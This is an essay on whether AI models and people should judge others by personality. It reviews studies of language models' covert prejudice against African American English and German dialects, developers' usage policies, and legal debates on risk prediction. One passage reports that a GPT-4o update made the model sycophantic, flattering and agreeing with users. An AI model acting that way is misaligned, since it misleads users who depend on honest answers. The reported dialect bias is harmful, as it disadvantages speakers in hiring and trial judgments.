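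When GPT-4 was asked openly about African Americans, its top five words were all favourable, including "passionate" and "intelligent". The words it linked most strongly with African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also tended to match writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

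In the study's trial experiment, models judged cases from single tweets, which no court does. The trial figures also combine translated pairs with unrelated tweets, so part of the difference may come from what people wrote about. But the study showed that developers could train a model to speak well of a group without removing its prejudice against the way many members of that group write, and that larger models were more prejudiced against the dialect even though they understood it better.

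Those models are now outdated, but newer ones have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English. On average, the share of "yes" answers fell by about 31 percentage points. Sixteen models also rated the writer as less intelligent.

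In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by about 3 points on average, but 18 rated the same people as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the bias that auditors most often look for. An employer who tested a hiring tool by swapping Emily for Lakisha could conclude that it was fair, or even favored Black applicants, and miss the much larger effect of dialect.

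The biggest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. That question is about the writing, and a model might answer it by correctly predicting many employers' reactions. Questions about intelligence or self-discipline are about the writer, and the choice of dialect gives no reason to answer them differently. The evidence is limited because the hireability result rests on only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg wrote for the study, and developers have released newer models since the tests ended in March 2026.

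The problem extends beyond America. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a passage in a dialect such as Bavarian beside the same passage in standard German, then asked them to make decisions about the writers, such as which one should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers. The models' choices followed the stereotypes that Germans hold about dialect speakers. The task required the models to send one writer to each stall, so it doesn't show whether they would have said, if allowed, that they couldn't infer a writer's career from a Wikipedia passage.

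Letting a model reason before it answers may help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning greatly reduced stereotyped associations in GPT and Claude models but made no statistically significant difference in Gemini or Llama models. The tests covered associations such as the one between "Black" and guilt, which is a different task from judging a person by a paragraph they wrote.

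### How the question changes the verdict

An employer who asks a model to compare two applicants may get a more biased answer than one who asks about each separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet together instead of one at a time, the gap between the two versions' ratings grew for most traits. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average. Some other versions of Llama did not show the same increase.

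Kondapally and colleagues then trained one model to give both versions the same score. The training narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others, and it worked less reliably when the model saw both tweets at once. Until there is a better method, an employer who uses a model has reason to have it assess each application separately against fixed criteria, as interviewers do in a structured interview, because this would reduce the bias, though not remove it.

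A model's judgment of a person also depends on the role the user asks about. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten models the same 260 statements in four kinds of English and asked about the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. Compared with standard English, African American English made negative words about 3% more likely when the speaker was a possible tenant and about 24% more likely when the speaker was a possible neighbour. For neighbours, Nigerian Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign".

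Abdullah and Orji measured the probabilities of words, not decisions, and most of the effects were small. As a check, they replaced the statements with trivial facts, such as whether the person liked red or blue. The probabilities still changed, and dialect changed them only modestly more. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for roommates, so some of what looks like prejudice may come from a model processing unfamiliar text poorly. Being turned down for that reason would harm an applicant as much as being turned down because of a stereotype.

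Naming a person's group can also change a model's judgment, though not always in the same direction. Hofmann and colleagues got more favourable answers when they named African Americans explicitly. Bui and colleagues found more bias when they told a model that someone writes in a German dialect than when they showed it the dialect. An employer therefore can't assume that stating an applicant's background will make a model less biased.

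Users' wishes can also sway an answer. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, even though the company's own rules forbade this. Someone who types "He's a narcissist, isn't he?" about her boyfriend makes clear which answer she wants. She can test the model's answer by starting a new conversation and telling the story as he might tell it. If the model now sides with him, its first answer depended on who was telling the story.

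### Hearing one side

Even a perfectly unbiased model that hears from only one partner has to allow for what the other might say. How much a one-sided account can establish depends on whether it describes acts or only character.

Suppose that 1,000 people complain to a chatbot about their partners, and that 100 of them live with someone dangerous. Of those 100, 90 call the partner "controlling". So do 270 of the other 900, some of them after a single bad row. Of the 360 people who use the word, then, 90 live with someone dangerous, or 25%. Now suppose that 40 of the 100, but only 9 of the 900, report that their partner has taken their phone and blocked the door to stop them leaving. Of the 49 people who report this, 40 live with someone dangerous, or about 82%.

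These numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference applies generally. Angry people often exaggerate about someone's character, but fewer invent a particular event. In the example, 60 of the 100 people in danger reported no such event, so reading too much into silence is also dangerous.

Dialect may affect whose account a model believes. All 19 models that Törnberg tested were more likely to find anger in messages written in African American English. If a woman used that dialect to describe a violent boyfriend, a model might therefore mistake the abuse for a mutual quarrel. Törnberg did not test accounts of quarrels, so developers should check whether this happens.

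### Guessing what the user is like

The same prejudices can affect people who only want help with a letter. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study in which Eve Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Speakers of varieties such as Nigerian English rated the replies to those varieties as more stereotyping and condescending than the replies to standard English. GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its replies were more stereotyping.

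Training may be part of the cause. Developers often use a reward model, a second program that scores possible answers, to train a language model to give higher-scoring answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models tended to give lower scores to text in African American English and to steer conversations towards the English that white Americans use.

A model can reasonably adapt to a user. A nurse who mentions her job will probably welcome medical terms. If a message suggests that the user is a child, extra caution is reasonable, as long as an adult mistaken for a child can correct the model. A fair test is whether users would object if they knew what the model had changed and why. A man who asks in Nigerian Pidgin how to appeal against a tax penalty might be glad of a reply in Pidgin, but he would object if the model left out his strongest ground of appeal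 because it assumed he was uneducated.

### Would people accept a moral score?

In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2023) asked a representative sample of 446 people in Britain how acceptable it would be for AI to score 17 psychological traits.

| Kind of trait | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 40% | 26% |
| Mental health | 49% | 24% |
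| Other | 35% | 29% |

The remaining respondents were neutral, so only a minority rejected moral scoring. People objected more to scores for bad traits, such as racism, than to scores for good ones, such as benevolence. They were also more likely to accept a score if they expected AI to measure the trait well.

Purcell and Bonnefon doubt that better technology will win everyone over, because people think their own morals are too unusual for a machine to grasp. They sorted people into 16 moral profiles, based on whether each person scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants saw an unlabelled bar chart of how common the profiles were and guessed which bar was theirs. In one study, 88% underestimated how common theirs was. A second group did much the same even when paid for correct guesses. In a further study, many people expected AI to do worse with unusual profiles,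 and those who expected this most strongly also thought it would do worse with their own.

This shows that people overrate how rare their profile is, but not that they are wrong to resist being scored. Two people who both score high on care and low on authority can still differ in whether they would return a lost wallet. The respondents were also thinking about machines scoring people in general. Someone who wants to know about a boyfriend or a job applicant is using the score rather than being scored, and may find it more acceptable.

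### What developers' rules cover

Developers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, and separate documents about how the model should behave. The table shows how OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* apply to the three requests.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Is my boyfriend a narcissist? | Bans evaluating people by their social behaviour or personal traits, with no stated exception for private questions | Requires a qualified person to review any diagnosis of a mental health condition |
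| Which applicant is trustworthy? | Applies the same ban, and requires human review of high-stakes actions in employment | Requires qualified review, and disclosure to applicants, when a model ranks them; bans trustworthiness scores "without notification or their consent" |
| How dangerous is this man? | Bans predicting crime solely from traits or profiling; requires approval for police use | Bans suggesting police decisions, including whom to investigate, and monitoring people's online activities without consent |

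OpenAI has enforced its rules in cases like the last one. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities for activity that included large-scale monitoring and profiling.

OpenAI bans evaluating people by their social behaviour but doesn't define "social behavior" or "personal traits". Read literally, the ban would stop anyone from asking whether a friend had been rude, which the company almost certainly doesn't intend. An employer can't tell from the policy whether a model is barred from commenting on an applicant's missed deadlines or may do so as long as a human reviews the decision.

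Anthropic's phrase about notification and consent is also unclear, because a company could argue that telling applicants about a trust score is enough, even if they don't agree to it. An earlier version of the policy prohibited such scores without exception. The rules on human review, however, have become stricter. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the requirement to uses where consumers see the model's output. The current policy applies it to anyone who uses a model to screen or rank job candidates.

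Neither usage policy covers one-sided accounts or when a model should warn someone about a partner. Both are addressed to users, so they largely don't cover a model's unstated guesses about the user. It also isn't clear who is supposed to review a diagnosis when a woman asks a model about her boyfriend.

Rules for the models' own behaviour could fill these gaps. Anthropic's constitution sets out the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, covers rules about taking an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty, upholding fairness and avoiding sycophancy. Such rules favour a careful answer about the boyfriend, but they leave a lot open, since a model could express uncertainty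 by calling him "probably" a narcissist.

### Three answers

Suppose the woman writes that her boyfriend forgot her birthday, talked about himself all through dinner with her parents, and called her too sensitive when she complained. A good answer might be:

"He forgot your birthday, dominated the dinner, and brushed you off when you said you were hurt. Being brushed off like that would bother many people, whatever he is like in general. I can't tell from one evening whether he's a narcissist, and he might describe what happened differently. Some people talk too much when they're nervous. Has he dismissed your feelings like this before, and what happened when you told him?"

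The answer takes her complaint seriously and clearly judges the one act that can be judged without a theory of his personality. "Narcissist" can mean a self-centred person or someone with narcissistic personality disorder, which a clinician diagnoses after an assessment, and three incidents can't establish either. She loses little by not using the word, because if he keeps dismissing her feelings she has a reason to leave him without it, and if he apologises and changes, it would have misled her.

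An employer hiring someone to lock up a shop and bank the takings asks a model which of two applicants is more trustworthy. One reports three years as a cashier and names a manager who will vouch for her. The other has never handled money at work, has an eight-month gap in his record, and writes informally. The model should not call either of them more trustworthy. It can point out that the first applicant has relevant experience, which the employer can confirm by calling the manager, and that the second application contains no evidence for or against his honesty. The gap could mean illness, caring for a relative, or a long search for work. He may write informally because of his dialect, or because nobody taught him to write an application letter.

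The model could then suggest asking both applicants what they would do if the till were £20 short, and scoring each answer before comparing them. If the employer has to choose today, the model can say that the first applicant has the stronger record for this job, because that compares evidence rather than character. If the second applicant had written that his last employer dismissed him for taking money, the model should still point that out, because it is directly relevant to the work.

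The model should not give the police unit a numerical rating. Suppose the young man has posted violent song lyrics, a photograph of a kitchen knife and the sentence "someone's going to pay for this". A rating of seven out of ten would hide which of these posts produced it. It would also seem to rest on data about how often people with similar posts become violent, and the model has no such data for him. He may be quoting a song, showing off a present or complaining about a parking fine, or someone else may run the account.

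A post that threatens a named person at a particular place and time would be different, because making a threat is an act. Somebody should check it at once, whatever the writer's personality. If a teacher or relative shows such a post to a chatbot, it should tell them plainly to contact the police. Under Anthropic's policy, though, the police could not use Claude to search posts and suggest whom to investigate. That rule will sometimes cause them to miss a useful warning, but it also prevents them from running everyone's posts through a model every night, which would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

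### When restraint is a mistake

Many people will find answers like these evasive. A friend who heard about the birthday might say that the boyfriend sounds selfish, and most people would rather have that friend than one who answers every question with another question. Restraint can also be a pretense. A model that lists a man's worst acts and then declines to judge him still tells the user what to think, but avoids responsibility for it.

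These are good objections to vagueness, and a model can meet many of them by being as definite as the person's actions justify. If a husband has lied to his wife about money five times, a model should tell her not to rely on what he says about money. That is a narrower judgment about him than calling him a liar in general, which would also cover how he treats his friends and employer, something she may not have mentioned.

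The objection is most serious when the user is in danger. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend checks her phone, has taken her bank card, and last week put his hands round her throat. Then she asks whether he is a narcissist. A model that responded by speculating about his side of the story could get her killed. Specialists in domestic violence treat choking as a sign of serious danger, whatever the attacker's personality. The model should tell her clearly that what she describes is dangerous and could get worse. It should give her the number of a domestic violence service and tell her to call the emergency services if she is in immediate danger. Since he checks her phone, it should also suggest using a device he can't see.

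The model still has only her side of the story, but that matters less here because of what she would do with the answer. Calling a helpline would do her boyfriend almost no harm if she has exaggerated, and it may save her life if she hasn't. If she asked the model to write to his employer calling him an abuser, her account alone would not be enough, because any mistake would harm him.

Avoiding labels can protect her too, because her boyfriend may be using the same chatbot. He could write that she lies about where she goes, hides money and flies into rages, and ask whether she has a personality disorder. All of this might be true, and she might be lying and hiding money because she is preparing to leave him. A diagnosis from the model would give him something to show her family or a family court, whereas a question about what happens when she does tell him where she is going would not.

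## When might judging by personality be justified?

The best case for judging by personality starts from the purpose of the judgment. For example, a woman's diagnosis could help her therapist decide how to treat her, but her abusive boyfriend could also show it to a family court. John Monahan made an early version of this argument for American courts.

Monahan argues that a judge passing sentence should count a risk factor only if it also bears on blame. Earlier crimes qualify because they make another crime more likely and many people think they make the latest one worse. Youth or a violent childhood may also predict violence, but nobody deserves extra years in prison for them, or for being quick to anger. Monahan accepts that many sentencing laws also aim to prevent crime, but argues that as long as blame plays any part in setting a sentence, it limits what else a judge may consider.

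Civil commitment confines people with a mental disorder because of the danger they pose, without assigning blame. For this purpose, Monahan would let courts use anything that validly predicts violence, with one exception. Permitted predictors include personality and personality disorders, both of which he would exclude at sentencing. Impulsiveness falls under both headings, so courts could consider it for commitment however it is classified. In one large American study, psychiatric patients who scored one standard deviation higher on an anger scale had 52% higher odds of committing a violent act within months of leaving hospital.

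The exception is race or ethnicity. American constitutional law requires an exceptionally strong reason for classifying people by race, and Monahan thinks the evidence falls far short of providing one. In the same study, race correlated with violence at only 0.12, and removing it from the models hardly changed their accuracy.

His principle wouldn't let a state confine a healthy man with a bad temper, because commitment laws typically require a mental illness that makes the person dangerous. But the absence of blame also removes a protection, because a patient has no deserved sentence after which he must be released, as a robber does. Most commentators think American states call the commitment of sex offenders "civil" to get round the limits on punishment, such as the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same crime. Monahan replies that if they are right, courts should strike down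 the laws rather than keep them and forbid evidence that makes commitment decisions more accurate. That is a fair reply about evidence, but much then depends on whether the courts have labelled the confinement correctly.

### Risk within the limits of desert

Christopher Slobogin, in *Principles of Risk Assessment* (2018), would let courts consider personality even when deciding punishment. He thinks Chief Justice Roberts's statement that the law punishes people for what they do can't be taken quite literally, because the Supreme Court has upheld death sentences based on predictions of future danger. If the law may consider risk, he argues, it has no reason to require that evidence of risk also show guilt. He compares a young man with psychopathic tendencies and one earlier crime with an older woman who has schizophrenia and committed the same crime. A court that looked only at their records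 would have to treat them as equally dangerous, although the man is much more likely to offend again.

In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) proposes that the legislature set a range of sentences for each crime according to what offenders deserve, such as three to ten years for armed robbery. A parole board would have to release each prisoner at the end of the minimum sentence unless a statistical tool showed a high risk that the prisoner would commit a violent crime. Slobogin wants to shrink the prison population. He cites an audit of three states' prisons which estimated that about half the prisoners would be released if danger were the only reason for holding anyone.

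The tool would have to forecast serious violence, not just any arrest, and its developers would have to test it on people like the prisoner. Slobogin wrote in 2018 that race should never be a risk factor, but in his 2021 article he would let a tool score Black and white defendants differently to correct for biased policing. Three arrests might then count for less against a Black defendant in a city where police arrest Black people too readily. He would count other facts that aren't crimes only if they appreciably improve the forecast, and he prefers ones that people can change, such as drug abuse and impulsiveness. Virginia dropped employment and marital status from its tool in 2013 because they added little to the forecast. By the same test, a court would probably have to ignore callousness and charm, which added almost no predictive power beyond offenders' records in research on the psychopathy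 checklist. Slobogin expects few existing tools to meet all his requirements.

Slobogin's requirement that a test have an AUC of about 0.75 is less protective than it looks. He takes the figure from the "clear and convincing" evidence a state needs before it may detain a mentally ill person, which lawyers conventionally put at 75% certainty. But an AUC measures how well a test ranks people who will offend above those who won't, not how certain we can be about any one of them. If only one prisoner in ten will be violent, a test with that AUC can be wrong about three out of four of the prisoners it flags. Slobogin also asks for an estimate of the probability that a prisoner will offend, and most of the protection has to come from that second requirement.

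The harder question is whether the punishment is deserved. Under this system, if two men committed the same robbery, one could serve three years and the other ten, and the difference might come down to a score for impulsiveness. Slobogin can say that neither man served more than he deserved. But release after three years is the default, so the state has to justify holding the second man for seven more, and it does so with a forecast of what he will do.

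Slobogin's answer depends on the punishment a person deserves being vague. In a survey he ran with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, people read about an owner who let his pit bulls escape and kill someone. Even after the researchers set aside the most extreme answers, the punishments people chose ranged from one day to the death penalty. This is good evidence that people disagree about what the owner deserves, but weaker evidence that he deserves every sentence in that range equally. Slobogin needs the second claim to justify using a forecast to choose among those sentences.

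### Are people any better at judging character?

Judges, parole officers and managers were assessing people long before software did. If they do it less accurately than a formula, it seems odd to object only to the formula. This is the parity argument, and a good deal of research supports its premise that formulas are more accurate.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania granted parole in the late 1970s. An interviewer met each prisoner, rated such things as his risk of future crime and his potential for assault, and made a recommendation. The parole board followed it in all but one of 743 cases. Within a year, about a quarter of the released prisoners had committed a crime, absconded or broken the terms of their parole. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with these outcomes. A formula that used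 only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. The interviewers were better at predicting how serious any new crimes would be, with a correlation of 0.27, but the correlation for a record of past heroin use was 0.45.

A critic could say that the interviewers had already kept the worst prisoners in prison, so nobody could test the forecasts about them. This objection has some merit, since the board released only about 85% of the men. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics need a new excuse for each of many studies. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports a review of 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

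Recht thinks formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score forecasts by their average success. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 30 of them will reoffend. Someone who has only the files has no basis for telling the prisoners apart, and so should give them all the same probability, *p*. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for reoffending and 0 for not. The average penalty is then

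0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*².

The penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the group's actual rate. A parole officer who gives everyone 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25. One who gives different guesses for identical files will do worse than 0.21 unless she is lucky. A formula that counts past cases will give a *p* close to 0.3 if the next prisoners resemble the last ones.

To beat the formula, the officer has to know something that isn't in the file. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began this debate, imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg. Anyone who has seen the cast will predict that Friday better than the formula. But Meehl argued that experts see such exceptions too often, so somebody should count how often they turn out to be right. Recht accepts the arithmetic but points out that people affected by a decision care more about their own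 case than about the average.

The parity argument is a good objection to replacing a score with a hunch, but a much weaker defence of judging by *personality*. In Pennsylvania, the interviewers assessed character, while the formula that beat them counted convictions and broken rules. The research mainly shows that people are bad at combining evidence of any kind. Dawes and colleagues describe another study in which pathologists rated nine features of biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. The pathologists' overall impressions barely predicted how long the patients lived, but a formula using the same nine ratings did modestly better. An interviewer's separate impressions of an applicant might also be useful if a formula combined them and somebody checked the results.

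A practice does not become legitimate because a machine does it no worse than a manager. If managers should not reject people for their faces, they should not use a program to do it either, even one that reads faces more accurately, and the similarity is a reason to stop both. The comparison with managers is most persuasive when somebody has to be turned away, as when fifty people apply for one job, because a less accurate method would not help the applicants as a group. But managers have different prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another, whereas managers who all use the same program will all reject her.

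### Who should have to prove it?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would make the people who want to use such programs justify them first. Their target is any system that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decides about that person on the strength of it. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, a hiring platform and a life insurance tool. In each of the eight they found at least partial evidence of the same seven faults:

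- A correct prediction may still lead to a bad decision.
- The outcome in the data isn't the one that anybody cares about.
- The people in the data differ from those whom the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict people's lives very well.
- The system works worse for some groups than for others.
- Proper appeals would cost so much that they would use up the savings.
- People learn to game the score.

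They illustrate the problem with an imaginary state that abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident can now get a licence. At first there are fewer crashes. But neighbourhood predicts risk, so families move to get their children a licence. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe and start driving less carefully. Those who fail can appeal, but they don't know what to appeal against.

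Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", although in the 2024 version they say instead that the approach fails on its own terms. They require a stronger justification when the state is deciding, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of handing out an opportunity. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm, so the parity argument is still relevant. One of their alternatives, drawing lots among the applicants who meet a minimum standard, would suit many employers. If conscientiousness scores barely help to predict which of two applicants will do better work, an employer who draws lots at least doesn't claim to know.

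Their argument is about programs trained only on convictions, not about personality. It doesn't cover a printed personality questionnaire with a fixed scoring key. It may not cover a chatbot that calls a job applicant untrustworthy either, since nobody trained the chatbot to predict anything specific about employees. But that doesn't count in the chatbot's favour, because nobody can check whether its judgment is right unless someone has said what it is supposed to predict.

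Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest that people planning a system start by deciding what they would ask an oracle that knew the future, and then compare that question with the data they have. A shopkeeper who is hiring might ask whether an applicant will steal from him. His records show only which employees he caught stealing, and they can't show how the applicants he rejected would have behaved.

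Coston and colleagues also ask whether a score measures what its name suggests or something related. Psychologists struggled for years to show that tests of social intelligence measured anything more than general intelligence. A conscientiousness score based on cover letters could have the same problem if it mostly reflects how much schooling people have had. Coston and colleagues add that a valid system may still be unjustified, since accuracy is only one of the things that matter.

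### Helping people, or asking them first

A personality score used to decide who gets help is easier to defend than one used to decide whom to lock up, but it has to be based on traits that predict who will benefit, which a risk score doesn't measure. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 impulsive prisoners would reoffend without a course in controlling anger, and 40 would after taking it. Out of 100 callous prisoners, 80 would reoffend without the course and 78 after it. A prison that gave the places to the riskiest prisoners would choose the callous group and prevent two of them from reoffending, when it could have prevented 20 of the impulsive group from doing so.

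Records of past help can also skew a program's recommendations. Coston and colleagues give the example of hotline staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. If investigators got some families the help they needed, those families will look safe in the records. A program that learns from the records may then recommend not investigating similar families.

Help is usually scarce as well, so somebody who needs it misses out when the score is wrong. One of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined chose patients for extra medical care by predicting their medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Costs are a poor guide to need when people have unequal access to care, and the system underestimated how ill Black patients were.

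Judging by personality raises fewer problems when people choose it for themselves. A woman who takes a personality test to help her think about careers can compare the result with what she knows about herself, and ignore it if it seems wrong. Her consent would mean much less if she would lose a job or a cheaper insurance premium by refusing. Her consent also covers only her. If she gives a chatbot ten years of messages and asks what her family is like, she is asking it to judge her sister without her sister's consent.

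### Five conditions

These arguments suggest five conditions for judging someone by personality:

1. Nobody uses the judgment to assign blame. This is Monahan's condition.
2. The trait improves the forecast beyond what the person's conduct already shows. This is stricter than Slobogin's rule, which applies to any fact that isn't a crime.
3. The burden is no greater than the evidence warrants. Jorgensen's demand for beliefs that a little more information wouldn't overturn points the same way.
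4. The person has a real chance to contest the judgment, which means seeing the evidence, correcting it and getting the decision changed.
5. The person has agreed to the judgment or stands to benefit from it.

Each answers a different worry, so they can pull apart. The table applies them to five decisions.

| Decision | No blame | Adds to conduct | Burden fits evidence | Can contest | Consent or benefit |
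|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prison term | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Barely | No |
| Place on a treatment programme | Yes | If the trait predicts who benefits | Yes, if refusing costs nothing | Yes, with a second assessment | Yes, for those who get a place |
| Job as an airline pilot | Yes | Unclear | Depends how one counts | Partly | Weak consent |
| Car premium | Yes | Little, if the insurer records driving | Yes, if the difference is small | Barely | Weak consent |
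| Choice of flatmate | Yes | Often | Yes | No | Yes, if both people know |

Accuracy and blame conflict when setting the prison term. STABLE-2007, which rates traits such as impulsiveness and hostility among other things, improves forecasts about sex offenders. It may therefore meet the second condition, but it fails the first. Leaving the decision to a parole board doesn't remove the conflict. Monahan notes that some states treat sentencing mainly as retribution and parole as crime control, so a score that a judge had to ignore could keep the same man in prison five years later. To him, being denied release a year early would feel much like being sentenced to an extra year.

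The treatment programme meets every condition as long as it is only treatment. But if the parole board expects prisoners to have finished the course, a man who doesn't get a place, or who turns one down, may serve extra months. Using the score to give one prisoner a place can then keep another in prison longer, and the second man needs the same protections as anyone facing a burden.

Airlines can learn a lot from conduct, for example by watching how a candidate and a colleague handle an engine failure in a simulator. A personality test might still reveal things a simulator can't, such as how someone copes with months of strain. Suppose the test picks out candidates who are five times likelier than others to endanger a flight, but their risk is still only 5 in 10,000. If airlines rejected 10,000 such people, 9,995 of them would have flown safely, so the test is a very poor basis for judging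 any one of them. Yet an airline with plenty of good candidates might reasonably act on it, because a crash would kill passengers who never agreed to the risk. The third condition can't settle the matter until somebody decides how much one person may have to lose for the safety of strangers. A student who hasn't started training loses less than a captain with twenty years of safe flights, and the captain's record is also much better evidence than the test. The captain may also stop answering honestly if her answers could end her career.

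An insurer can adjust a car premium to match weak evidence more closely than most decisions allow. If a personality score raises a driver's expected claims by 4%, the insurer can charge 4% more for the part of the premium that covers claims, whereas an employer must either hire an applicant or reject her. The premium can therefore meet the third condition but still fail the second, because an insurer that already records how someone drives gains little from a guess about her temperament. The score could still add something for new drivers, the people Admiral had in mind, because they have no driving record yet.

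Choosing a flatmate fits the list least well, because the decision is about personality itself rather than something personality might predict. A man who has paid his rent on time for ten years may still be unbearable to live with, and someone who wants a quiet home has good reason to ask whether he is quiet. She doesn't need to offer him an appeal or produce a validity study, since she would have to share a kitchen with him and he can look for another room. But she isn't entitled to run his old posts through a language model without telling him, because he only agreed to meet for coffee and the model might mark him down for his dialect. A company that lets 500 flats would have even less justification for doing this, since it won't be living with its tenants.
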